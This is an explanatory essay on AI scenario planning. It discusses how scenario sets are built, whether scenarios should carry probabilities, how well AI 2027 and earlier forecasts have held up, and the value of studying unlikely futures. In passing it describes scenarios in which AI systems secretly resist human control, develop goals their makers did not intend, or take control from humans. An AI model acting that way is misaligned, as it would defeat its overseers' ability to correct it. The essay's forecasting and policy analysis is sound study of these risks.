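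CFG chose its scenarios mostly by judgment. It started with 25 parameters and kept nine that were important and fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 combinations. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it judged incompatible. For example, it thought the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research. A rule like this removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The team sorted the rest into about ten storylines, then turned these into the five published scenarios after experts commented on them.

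Convergence Analysis itself ended up with a small grid of scenarios, which varied in how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes using these scenarios to compare three strategies for governing AI: developing it cooperatively, trying to stay ahead of rivals, and a global moratorium.

### What the axes leave out

Each of these shortcuts removes some futures, and readers of the set cannot easily tell which. One of CFG's rules removed more than CFG seems to have intended. It assumed that, without an international agreement, no developer could be a year ahead of all its rivals while America's lead over China was less than a year. That is right if the leading developer is American, but the rule also discards futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because America then has no lead at all. After Chinese companies such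 as DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download, CFG revised its scenarios and added an ending in which AI development is spread more widely around the world.

CFG also left some futures out on purpose. It dropped the combination in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. This is a sensible way to prepare for misuse but a poor basis for deciding whether to restrict such models, because officials would never see the benefits of these models without the harm.

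The British set has gaps of the same kind. In the three scenarios with more capable AI, adoption is rated 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science admits that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that laws, habits or public distrust could prevent this. The only scenario with a 5 for capability has a 1 for security. So the set misses the kind of future that *AI 2027* covers in its "slowdown" ending, where the superintelligence obeys a small committee.

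The axes also reflect the planners' interests. CFG did not use job losses as a parameter because it thought they depended largely on how capable AI becomes, while the British office gave job losses their own axis. An employment ministry would therefore learn much more about its training scheme from the British set, and a ministry worried about war between the United States and China would learn more from CFG's.

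The other common complaint is that the stories lack detail. In Transformation Economy, half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, but the scenario doesn't include their ages, where they live or how long they search. Officials therefore cannot work out how many training places to provide or where to put them until departments add these details themselves.

The Department of Health and Social Care did add them. It kept most of the office's uncertainties but reinterpreted them for health. "Access", for example, became whether hospitals and care services have the infrastructure to use AI. The department also extended the scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check that the scenarios were credible and complete.

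But the department used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed AI would be highly capable, on the grounds that its real question was how the health system would use it. That may well be right, but without the two slower scenarios, nobody would notice if a plan depended on AI improving quickly. In effect, the department decided that those scenarios were too unlikely to plan for, or too undemanding to be worth the time.

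### Should each scenario have a probability?

Most sets, including the British one and CFG's, leave such decisions to the reader. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting data or calculating probabilities can resolve risk but not deep uncertainty.

Derbyshire and colleagues give a fuller reason to be wary of probabilities. A probability depends on what people know now, but surprises come from what they don't know. Assessors may give an extreme outcome a low probability only because they know little about how it could happen, and readers may then dismiss it. In climate science, for example, undiscovered effects could make warming much worse than current estimates suggest.

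But few plans work in every scenario. Convergence Analysis, though it favours scenarios over forecasts for AI, accepts that planners then have to judge which scenarios are likelier. If the scenarios come without probabilities, people still use some, and are more likely to use bad ones. Suppose the training colleges cost £2 billion, and would be worth £6 billion if job losses are heavy and nothing if they are not. They are a good investment if the chance of heavy losses is more than one in three. Two of the five British scenarios have heavy losses, so an official with no other evidence might take the chance to be 40% and build. But the experts chose the original scenarios to be diverse and informative, not to match the odds, and the new set follows the same method. If the set had included one more hopeful scenario and one fewer bad one, the same official would have got 20% and cancelled the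 colleges, even though the real chance of heavy losses was the same.

Scenario sets can include probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* sets out three projections and gives the fastest, "Accelerated Pace", a 45% chance of happening within 36 months. Derbyshire and colleagues concede that "a subjective probability can be assigned to anything", but they doubt it helps much with surprises. The usual method of updating probabilities requires a complete list of possibilities at the start, and a surprise is often something nobody listed.

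A better reason to hesitate over giving the British scenarios probabilities is that they overlap, so it is unclear what would count as Slow Burn coming true, and the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. It is easier to put a probability on the feature that a decision depends on. For the colleges, that feature is heavy job losses by 2030, and they need to know whether the chance is more than one in three. Forecasters can estimate this without judging any of the stories as a whole. Convergence Analysis recommends scenarios partly as a way to find the right questions to forecast.

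It also matters whether planners build scenarios before or after estimating their probabilities. A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, the post in which Convergence Analysis set out its approach, argued that experts who disagree about when AI will reach some level may still agree about what would lead to what. If so, planners can build scenarios first and give them relative probabilities later. The reply was that the 14 parameters in the survey of experts make 91 pairs, and that experts might not agree on enough of them. That is a fair doubt about the scenarios' reliability, but building them first still makes sense for officials who are testing a plan. If officials first see that a scenario has a 5% probability, they may never look for the faults it would have exposed, some of which may be easy to fix.

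### Plausible, probable or surprising

Planners who avoid probabilities usually ask for "plausible" outcomes, a word that is supposed to let people imagine more extreme futures than "probable" would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether it has that effect.

In September 2021, 264 people with degrees, recruited through an online survey site, took a short lesson in scenario planning. They then saw diagrams of what could raise or lower covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with the latest figures, which were 2,989 deaths in August and a median house price of £264,244. Each participant gave a high and a low value for deaths the following February and for house prices a year later. Some had to give "surprising" values, others "plausible" ones and the rest "probable" ones.

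For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £190,000 for "surprising", £90,000 for "plausible" and £75,000 for "probable". The small difference between "plausible" and "probable" only just passed a lenient statistical test, and for covid deaths there was no reliable difference between them. The high values alone were not significantly higher for "plausible" than for "probable" on either topic, but they were significantly higher for "surprising" on both.

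The covid result is weaker than it looks. Half the participants saw a simple diagram of the causes of covid deaths and half saw a more complex one. With the simple diagram, the average gap was about 40,000 deaths for "surprising" and 4,000 for "plausible". With the complex one, it was about 10,000 for both. The answers in the first group varied so much that a few very large guesses probably account for most of the difference. The house price evidence is much stronger.

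The researchers expected people who saw more causes and connections to give wider ranges, but found no such effect on either topic. This is some evidence that a more detailed account of causes does not in itself make people consider more extreme outcomes.

The participants were not experts, and each spent about 20 minutes alone, whereas a real exercise can take several days and lets people challenge one another. The researchers also measured only how wide the ranges were, and people can widen a range without improving it. Other experiments have tested whether scenarios improve people's judgment, but this one shows only that asking for what is "plausible" is a weak way to get extremes.

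The Government Office for Science defined the ends of the British set's original axes as "plausible but extreme outcomes". If its experts understood "plausible" as these participants did, some of those ends may be close to what they already expected. This cannot be true of every axis, since the Take-Off scenario includes AI systems that secretly resist human control. But officials could easily check the others by asking experts what unemployment rate in 2030 would surprise them, and then testing the training scheme against that rate.

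Even this would only widen the range along axes the planners had already chosen. The participants who gave surprising answers imagined more deaths but did not have to think of a new cause. The office has a separate exercise that comes closer to requiring this. Officials imagine a shock, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event that nobody expects, and ask what it would do to their plan. For the training scheme, the shock might be a shortage of teachers, because experienced electricians can earn far more wiring data centres. The six uncertainties would not have led anyone to that problem.

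## How likely is a detailed scenario to be right?

Officials can test a training scheme against a shortage of teachers without believing the shortage will happen. *AI 2027*, however, is meant as a prediction, and a story full of dates, quantities and rival companies can be wrong in many places.

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, each 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two happen is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. After ten steps it is 35%, and the chance of the whole scenario is about 12%. Most people would guess a much higher figure. Even 90% is generous for a step as specific as the theft of one company's best model in a particular year. If each step is 80% likely, the chance of the whole scenario is about 1%.

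Multiplying the separate chances of a scenario's steps gives too low an answer when the steps share a cause. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave an example from that scenario in a podcast interview (Filan, 2026). In the scenario, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading company, then improves to superintelligence in about a year. Nobody knows how much computing power and research each gain in ability requires. If full automation of coding comes early, it probably required less than people expected, and the later gains probably require less too. As an invented example, if an early first step and a fast second step each have a 30% chance, multiplying gives a 9% chance of both. But if the second step is fast in 60% of the futures where the first comes early, the chance of both is 18%.

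### The exact story and its neighbourhood

Few decisions depend on every detail of a scenario coming true. In the tax office's detailed scenario, AI answers 60% of the calls, the remaining calls last 18 minutes on average, and the office needs 360 people. These numbers are very unlikely to all be exactly right. But if AI answers half the calls and the rest last 16 minutes, the office needs 400 people, and if it answers 70% and the rest last 20 minutes, the office needs 300. In all three cases a building for 500 is too big, though by less than the fall in calls suggests. These futures are all in the scenario neighbourhood, and the director should do much the same thing in each.

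If a decision depends on only three of the twenty steps, the chance that all three happen is 73%, and the decision isn't affected if the other seventeen are wrong. But one of the three may be the least certain step in the scenario. For example, if taxpayers' own AI assistants triple the number of calls, the director needs a bigger building, even if the scenario was right about the length of each call.

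Hanson puts the chance that the exact scenario in *The Age of Em* will happen at much less than one in a thousand, and the chance of something close to it at 10% or more. By these figures, the broader outcome is at least a hundred times as likely as the exact one.

The 10% still depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the analysis is useful in 30% of the futures where the assumptions hold, which is Hanson's minimum, and in none of the others. The assumptions then need a one-in-three chance of holding to give 10% overall. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that brain emulations will arrive before other human-level AI would get 1.5%. To keep Hanson's figure, that person would have to think that much of the book applies to other kinds of AI. Some of it may. In the review published alongside *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Sandberg argues that an economy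 able to copy its workers would probably grow radically, whether the workers were ems or some other AI. The chapters on em careers and mating would be harder to apply to other kinds of AI.

Choosing the most likely option at every step doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A story that follows the most likely option each month would contain no extraordinary events, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events, although critics could easily have attacked any that were added, because each specific event would have been very unlikely.

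The team tried to choose the most likely option on the biggest questions, such as whether AI would develop goals its makers did not intend. For details, it often had to choose something unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals in the story, in which AI systems come to value for their own sake things that help with almost any goal. Any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

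### The year in the title

An event can be more likely to happen on one date than on any other and still probably happen later. Here is an invented forecast of when AI will first do all the coding at a leading AI company.

| Period | Chance that it happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% |
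| 2030 | 10% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 17% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2027. The *median* is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. They differ because the forecast is skewed. The event can come only a little sooner than expected, but it can come decades later. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and also think there is a 74% chance that the event will come after it.

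*AI 2027* is a similar case. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-writers published the scenario in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They define human-level AI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander's introduction to the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

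Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and moved to 2028 about two months before publication. Lifland told Filan that the team changed the story little in response to its later forecasts, because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The team added its note about modes and medians to the website that month. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, still later compared the old mode with new medians or with the output of a new model. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median makes his estimate appear to have moved by three years, from 2027 to 2030, when his median had moved by two. The team conceded that it had not reported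 its old medians very prominently.

Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending might make readers think the team was more certain than it was. But superhuman AI arrives on the same date in both endings, so they don't show how uncertain that date was.

### How the 2021 scenario turned out

*What 2026 looks like* allows a longer test, because nearly all of the period it covers has passed. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, picked out 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine partly right or unclear, and seven wrong. The share judged fully right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. This decline is to be expected, because each year of the story builds on the one before.

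Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were ones that few people were making in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. He expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training their models within a year or so. He described models that write "notes to self" before answering, a technique now called chain of thought, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He also predicted American limits on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

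Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were mostly about things surrounding the technology. He thought new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo told Asterisk magazine (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) that he had basically missed on AI propaganda, which he had expected to split the internet into separate territories for people of different politics. He had also expected companies to train chatbots on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. An AI that played Diplomacy well arrived in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and it matched human players only while they didn't know it was an AI.

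Kokotajlo told Collier that he started from the technology of 2021 and asked what the obvious next step would be. The record suggests that this method works fairly well for predicting what AI companies will build over the next few years. It worked less well for factories, political movements and the public, and *AI 2027* depends a great deal on how governments behave. Kokotajlo thinks the newer scenario is easier to get right in that it covers fewer years, but harder in that it includes more technological change.

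### How fast is reality following *AI 2027*?

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario reaches some level after ten months and the world takes twenty, the pace is 50%.

The scenario's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October 2025.

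The mean over all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the authors considered these less informative than predictions about what AI could do. They averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They reported the less flattering figure of "roughly 65%".

They used the figure to adjust the story's dates. The scenario takes 21 months to get from its start in April 2025 to the start of 2027, and at 65% of the pace this would take 32 months. The progress from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also allowed for a probable slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

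According to a note added in July 2026, the pace now looked more like 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The higher figures are not quite comparable with the first because they leave out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the miss on SWE-bench. Newer data can reasonably replace old data, but part of the apparent improvement may come from that change.

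Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. By their own account, some were easy to get right. For example, the story describes companies training AI to follow a written list of rules, and the footnoted version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says this was already true at publication and "an easy one". The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI projects and the public becomes much more aware of AI, but by August the authors had seen no sign of the merger, and the survey they had chosen to measure awareness showed no rise.

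Outside graders have reached somewhat different conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything due by August 2025 in the scenario had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario therefore took six months, a little over 80% of the predicted pace.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, was less impressed. He argued that the most important part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up AI research, because it drives everything that happens in 2027, and that by the authors' own estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that he had misread the number. They had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which shifted the whole line for the speed-up over time down, but its slope was similar to what they expected.

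Made-up figures show how this can happen. Suppose the scenario has AI making research 1.2 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast a year later, a gain of 0.3. Its authors then decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Measured from the corrected starting point of 1.05, the gain is 0.2, or two-thirds of what they predicted. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2, it is 0.05, or a sixth.

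Newman corrected his post, but part of his objection still holds. If AI was helping researchers less at the start than the authors believed, the process expected to take off in 2027 has further to go. Lifland also acknowledged that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the score on the most important measure is based on an educated guess.

### The model behind the date

The most serious criticism of *AI 2027* concerns the calculations published alongside the story. These used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, such as 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI 2027* projected the time horizon forwards until it was long enough for AI to replace human programmers.

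The answer depends largely on the shape of the time-horizon curve. If the time horizon doubles every five months, it grows quickly but always stays finite. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then whether it started at one minute or one hour. In his original model, Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that speed up and 10% to slower growth. He now gives doublings that speed up about 90%.

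Lifland argues that the curve bends upwards because AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. Filan asked why that point should come in 2027 instead of, say, 2053. Lifland answered that this was perhaps the biggest limitation of the method. He had set the curve partly by asking himself how much harder it is to go from a one-minute task to a five-minute one than from a 100-year task to a 500-year one, and partly by checking it against past data. His argument makes an upward bend likely, but it doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite.

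The authors also made a plain mistake in 2025, when they shared a graph with a curve that did not match their model. By February 2026, METR's time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace that curve predicted, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that has AI replacing programmers in March 2027. Whether progress looks slower than forecast or roughly on schedule thus depends on the curve used for comparison.

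The simplest of the newer methods in the August 2026 update starts from Kokotajlo's guess that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, an excess of 1 over working unaided. He assumes that this excess doubles every five months and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20, an excess of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. A METR study measured speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year.

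The authors' forecasts for full automation of coding moved a long way in 2026.

| Median date | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. The forecasts from August onward assume that no non-technical factor, such as government intervention, slows progress.

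Kokotajlo's median is now close to the date in the story, where this milestone comes early in 2027. He and Lifland wrote the scenario together and see the same evidence, yet their medians differ by more than two years. They disagree even more about how late full automation could come. Kokotajlo gives it a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland does not reach 90% until October 2070. When a reader pointed out that the two forecasts were not converging, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

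### What does a good score show?

Who grades a scenario can affect its score. The fullest grading of *AI 2027* comes from two of its authors. They published all their scores, so others can check them, but they also decided which sentences counted as predictions and how to measure each one. Spicer was independent, but he spent only about an hour on his grades, relied mostly on intuition and changed several after hearing from Lifland. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It goes further than the other two by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standards later.

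A score also means little until one knows how easy the predictions were. The statement "AI will get better at coding in 2025" was certain to be right but too vague to help anyone. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later found fault with it to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. Nobody seems to have done so, and the nearest comparison is with forecasters who answered separate questions about 2025. They too overestimated SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's. These are only two measures, but on them *AI 2027* did about as well as the forecasters, or better.

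Comparing a scenario's predictions with those of people who hold a rival view is more important, and harder. A reader of Newman's post described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things go on much as before until early 2027, and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story would not show that the second is right. Newman thinks that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier change make similar predictions until AI is much more capable. Lifland disagreed, saying that anyone who looked carefully would find plenty of evidence earlier.

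If Newman is right, the good marks so far should change few minds. Suppose someone gives the explosive view a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were 1.2 times as likely on that view as on the slower one, the odds become 1.2 to four, and the 20% rises to 23%. If the events were three times as likely, it rises to 43%. This ratio matters far more than the number of correct predictions, and the published grades do not include it.

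Some of the correct details would not have changed any decision about safety. Knowing that OpenAI would earn $20 billion is useful to an investor, but a government would prepare for dangerous AI in much the same way if OpenAI earned $15 billion. The scenario was wrong about how far ahead the leading company would be, which matters much more. In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the real gap at zero to two months. A company with a nine-month lead can pause for three months to check whether its AI is safe and still be ahead. A one-month lead is too short for that, so a government that wants companies to have time for such checks needs rules that bind all of them.

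## When is it worth studying a future that will probably not happen?

Spending a year working out one future for advanced AI may be worthwhile even though that future will almost certainly not happen, because people often have to make decisions before they know which future they are in.

In the 1960s Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, and Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor, helped found decision analysis, a method for making choices under uncertainty. It includes a way to estimate a study's value before anyone carries it out, which Ronald Howard considered particularly important. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, by Raiffa and Schlaifer, also covered the value of information, which is zero for a study that could not change anyone's choice.

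*The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells an example that Howard published in 1966. A construction company is bidding for a government contract, which goes to the lowest sealed bid, and can pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. Suppose the work would cost the company £8 million, and its only rival is equally likely to bid £9 million or £12 million. Without a spy, the company can bid just under £9 million and earn a certain £1 million, or bid just under £12 million and earn £4 million half the time. The second option is better because it earns £2 million on average. With a spy, the company can always bid just under its rival and earn £2.5 million on average, so the spy is worth up to £0.5 million.

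If the rival might bid £7 million or £12 million instead, the spy is worth nothing. The company would lose money by undercutting £7 million, so it may as well bid just under £12 million whatever the spy reports.

In words, the value of a study is the average outcome when one makes the best choice after seeing the result, minus the average outcome of the best choice without the study. In symbols:

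V = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ E[U(a) | x] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *x* is a possible result of the study and P(x) is its probability. U(a) measures how well things turn out after choice *a*, E is an average over everything still unknown, and max means taking the best available choice.

People can learn something from a result without changing their decision. In an example from Linköping University, a sale gains 50 if some unknown proportion is at least 30%, and loses 200 otherwise. Four favourable cases in a sample of ten make it 79% likely that the proportion is high enough. The seller still declines, because the loss is four times the gain and selling makes sense only if that probability is above 80%. The sample had value before it was taken, because five favourable cases would have led to a sale.

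### A precaution that might not work

Suppose AI systems run a city's water pumps. For £2 million the city can install manual controls, in case the AI fails so badly that engineers have to shut it off. There is a 30% chance that the controls would work. If they do, they would avert £100 million of damage if the AI fails that badly, which has probability *p*. Before the city pays for the controls, a study would settle whether they work.

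| Chance of failure (*p*) | Average gain without the study (£ million) | Average gain with the study (£ million) | Value of the study (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (don't install) | 0 (don't install) | 0 |
| 5% | 0 (don't install) | 0.9 (install if they work) | 0.9 |
| 20% | 4 (install) | 5.4 (install if they work) | 1.4 |
| 50% | 13 (install) | 14.4 (install if they work) | 1.4 |

When *p* is below 2%, the study is worth nothing. Even controls certain to work would avert less than £2 million of damage on average, so the city would not install them whatever the study showed.

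When *p* is between 2% and about 6.7%, the controls are worth installing only if the study shows that they work. Without the study, they avert an expected 30% of 100*p*, which is less than they cost. There is a 30% chance that the study shows they work, in which case the city gains 100*p* − 2 by installing them. The study is therefore worth 0.3 × (100*p* − 2). At 5% this is 0.3 × 3, or £0.9 million.

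If the chance of failure is above about 6.7%, the city would install the controls without any study, so the study helps only if it shows that they don't work. There is a 70% chance that they don't, and finding this out saves £2 million, so the study is worth £1.4 million. That value stays the same however likely the failure becomes, so for this decision a future with a 7% chance is as worth studying as one with a 70% chance.

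Here *p* is the probability of the whole neighbourhood of similar scenarios, since the controls would help whether a bug caused the AI to fail in March or hackers caused it to fail in June.

### Five futures, five precautions

Now suppose the city faces five such futures, in which AI fails in the water supply, the power grid, the hospitals, the railway signals or the payment system. Each has a 5% chance and its own precaution, with the same costs and odds as before. The city's analysts can spend all their time on one precaution and settle for certain whether it works, which is worth £0.9 million. Or they can spend a fifth of their time on each precaution, with a chance *r* of settling each question. The five short studies are together worth 5 × *r* × £0.9 million, which is more than the value of the one long study if *r* is more than 0.2. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth £2.25 million.

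The threshold would be the same for any *p* above 2%, but it depends on the five futures being equally important. If one has a 6% chance and the other four have 2.5% each, a study that settles the question is worth £1.2 million for the first and £0.15 million for each of the rest. Studying all five roughly is then worth more than studying the first in detail only if *r* is above two-thirds.

This comparison also assumes that a short study gives either the right answer or none, but it may give a wrong one. *Value of Imperfect Information*, a set of university course notes for CEVE 421/521, calculates the value of a weather forecast that is sometimes wrong. Without a forecast, the best choice is to carry an umbrella every day, at a cost of $5. The imperfect forecast cuts the average cost to $3.55 and a perfect one would cut it to $1.50, so the imperfect forecast is worth about 41% as much as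 a perfect one.

A rough study can be worth much less than the full study. Suppose a quick look at the manual controls gives the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable answer then raises the chance that they work from 30% to 63%, which is enough to justify installing them when *p* is 5%. The quick look is worth £0.44 million, about half as much as the full study. But if it is right only 60% of the time, a favourable answer raises the chance to just 39%. The controls would then avert £1.96 million of damage on average and cost £2 million, so the city would ignore the answer, and five quick looks of that quality, one for each future, would be worth nothing.

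The reliability of a short study depends on what it has to find out. One paragraph was enough to find the problem with retraining, but not to work out how long a slowdown could safely last. Formulas for dividing effort have to allow for this difference.

### Learning the odds and learning what helps

The same arithmetic gives the value of forecasting how likely the AI is to fail, which the study of the controls did not address. Suppose the city thinks the chance of failure is 5%, and a forecasting project would move this to either 4% or 6%. The project is worth nothing, because the city would not install untested controls at either figure. If the project would instead move the estimate to 1% or 9%, with equal chances, it is worth £0.35 million, because the city would install the controls at 9%.

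Testing the controls is worth £0.9 million, which is more than the forecast is worth, and doing both is worth less than the sum of the two. Once the city knows whether the controls work, the forecast matters only if it puts the chance below 2%, and it adds only £0.15 million. With other numbers, the forecast could be worth more than the test.

Critics of *AI 2027* have often asked whether its date is right, which matters a great deal for decisions that depend on it. For a government deciding whether to fund better security at AI companies, the scenario may be more useful for showing how an AI model could be stolen and what would prevent it. Moving the date from 2027 to 2030 changes that decision only if the government would otherwise start too late or too early.

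Building something that helps can be worth more than either kind of learning. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, a chapter from a book for managers, compares a clairvoyant, who answers a question for a fee, with a wizard, who performs one miracle. When *p* is 5%, a clairvoyant who knows whether the manual controls work is worth £0.9 million to the city, while a wizard who makes them work is worth £3 million. The missing verification technology is a similar case, because somebody had to build it.

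### High stakes, long waits and choices that cannot be undone

Higher stakes make it worth studying less likely futures. If pump failure would cost £10 billion, the study has value whenever the chance of failure is above 0.02%. But its value never exceeds £1.4 million, because a city facing such a loss would readily spend £2 million on controls that might work. If the controls cost £200 million instead, the study is worth up to £140 million. Studies are therefore most valuable when both the loss and the precaution are very expensive. Slowing AI down for a decade, as *AI 2040* proposes, is an extreme case because it would cost far more than any study of whether it could work.

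Nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance, and thousands of disasters have chances somewhere in that range. A planner who relied on such estimates might conclude that all of them are worth studying. Grouping futures that call for the same precaution reduces the problem. For example, manual controls help after a cyberattack or a faulty software update, and the combined chance of such events is larger and easier to estimate than the chance of any one of them.

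A study can wait if there would be time to take the precaution after a warning. Suppose an alarm would reliably sound a year before the pumps failed, and the controls take six months to install. The city can wait for the alarm and install them only if it sounds, which is worth £1.4 million on average when *p* is 5%. Testing the controls beforehand adds only £0.07 million. If they take two years to install, the alarm comes too late, and the test is worth the full £0.9 million. The futures that most need studying now are those whose precautions take longer to prepare than any warning would allow. Futures that call for verification technology, which has a lead time of one or two years, may well be among them.

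A choice that nobody can undo also has to be studied before it is made. If the tax office's director signs the ten-year lease in 2027, a report on the helpline published in 2028 can help with that decision only if the lease has a break clause. Some AI decisions cannot be reversed at all. For example, once a company lets anyone download a model, it cannot recall the copies. Before such a choice, even an unlikely future in which it goes badly may be worth studying, because nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Waiting for more studies has disadvantages too, especially for a company whose rivals are only a month or two behind.

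### Planning for the futures where one matters most

Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that planners should focus on the futures where their work would do the most good, even if other futures are more likely. The discussion of *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* includes an example. A researcher thinks human-level AI is seven times as likely to come soon as to come late, but would have eight times as much impact if it came late. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives seven for the early future and eight for the late one, so the researcher should plan for the late one, even though it is less likely.

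*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have in a given future. People often claim that the earliest future has the most leverage, because few others are preparing for it and because AI is more likely to take control from humans in it. Forethought replies that later dates leave more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

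It also points out that preventing a takeover achieves more if the rest of the future goes well. Its two authors each estimated the chance that a future without a takeover would be close to the best possible. One gave 21% for 2027, 27% for 2035 and 14% for 2045, and the other gave 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. Both put 2035 highest. They thought fast progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while late dates would give authoritarian governments more influence.

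On these figures, planning for AI research to be automated by 2027 is as worthwhile as planning for 2035 if it would cut the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with one point for 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this. Donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People working on other problems, such as preventing coups, can probably do the most if automation comes in ten years or more. So planners who agree about the odds can still have good reasons to study different futures. Forethought adds that detailed plans based on existing safety techniques are most valuable if time is short, which is an argument for writing scenarios like *AI 2027* even if the early date is unlikely.

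One objection is that estimates of leverage are even less reliable than estimates of probability. If the researcher in the example has six times as much impact in the late future instead of eight, the conclusion reverses. Forethought admits that it might have ranked the dates differently on another day, and it presents its numbers mainly to show which factors matter.

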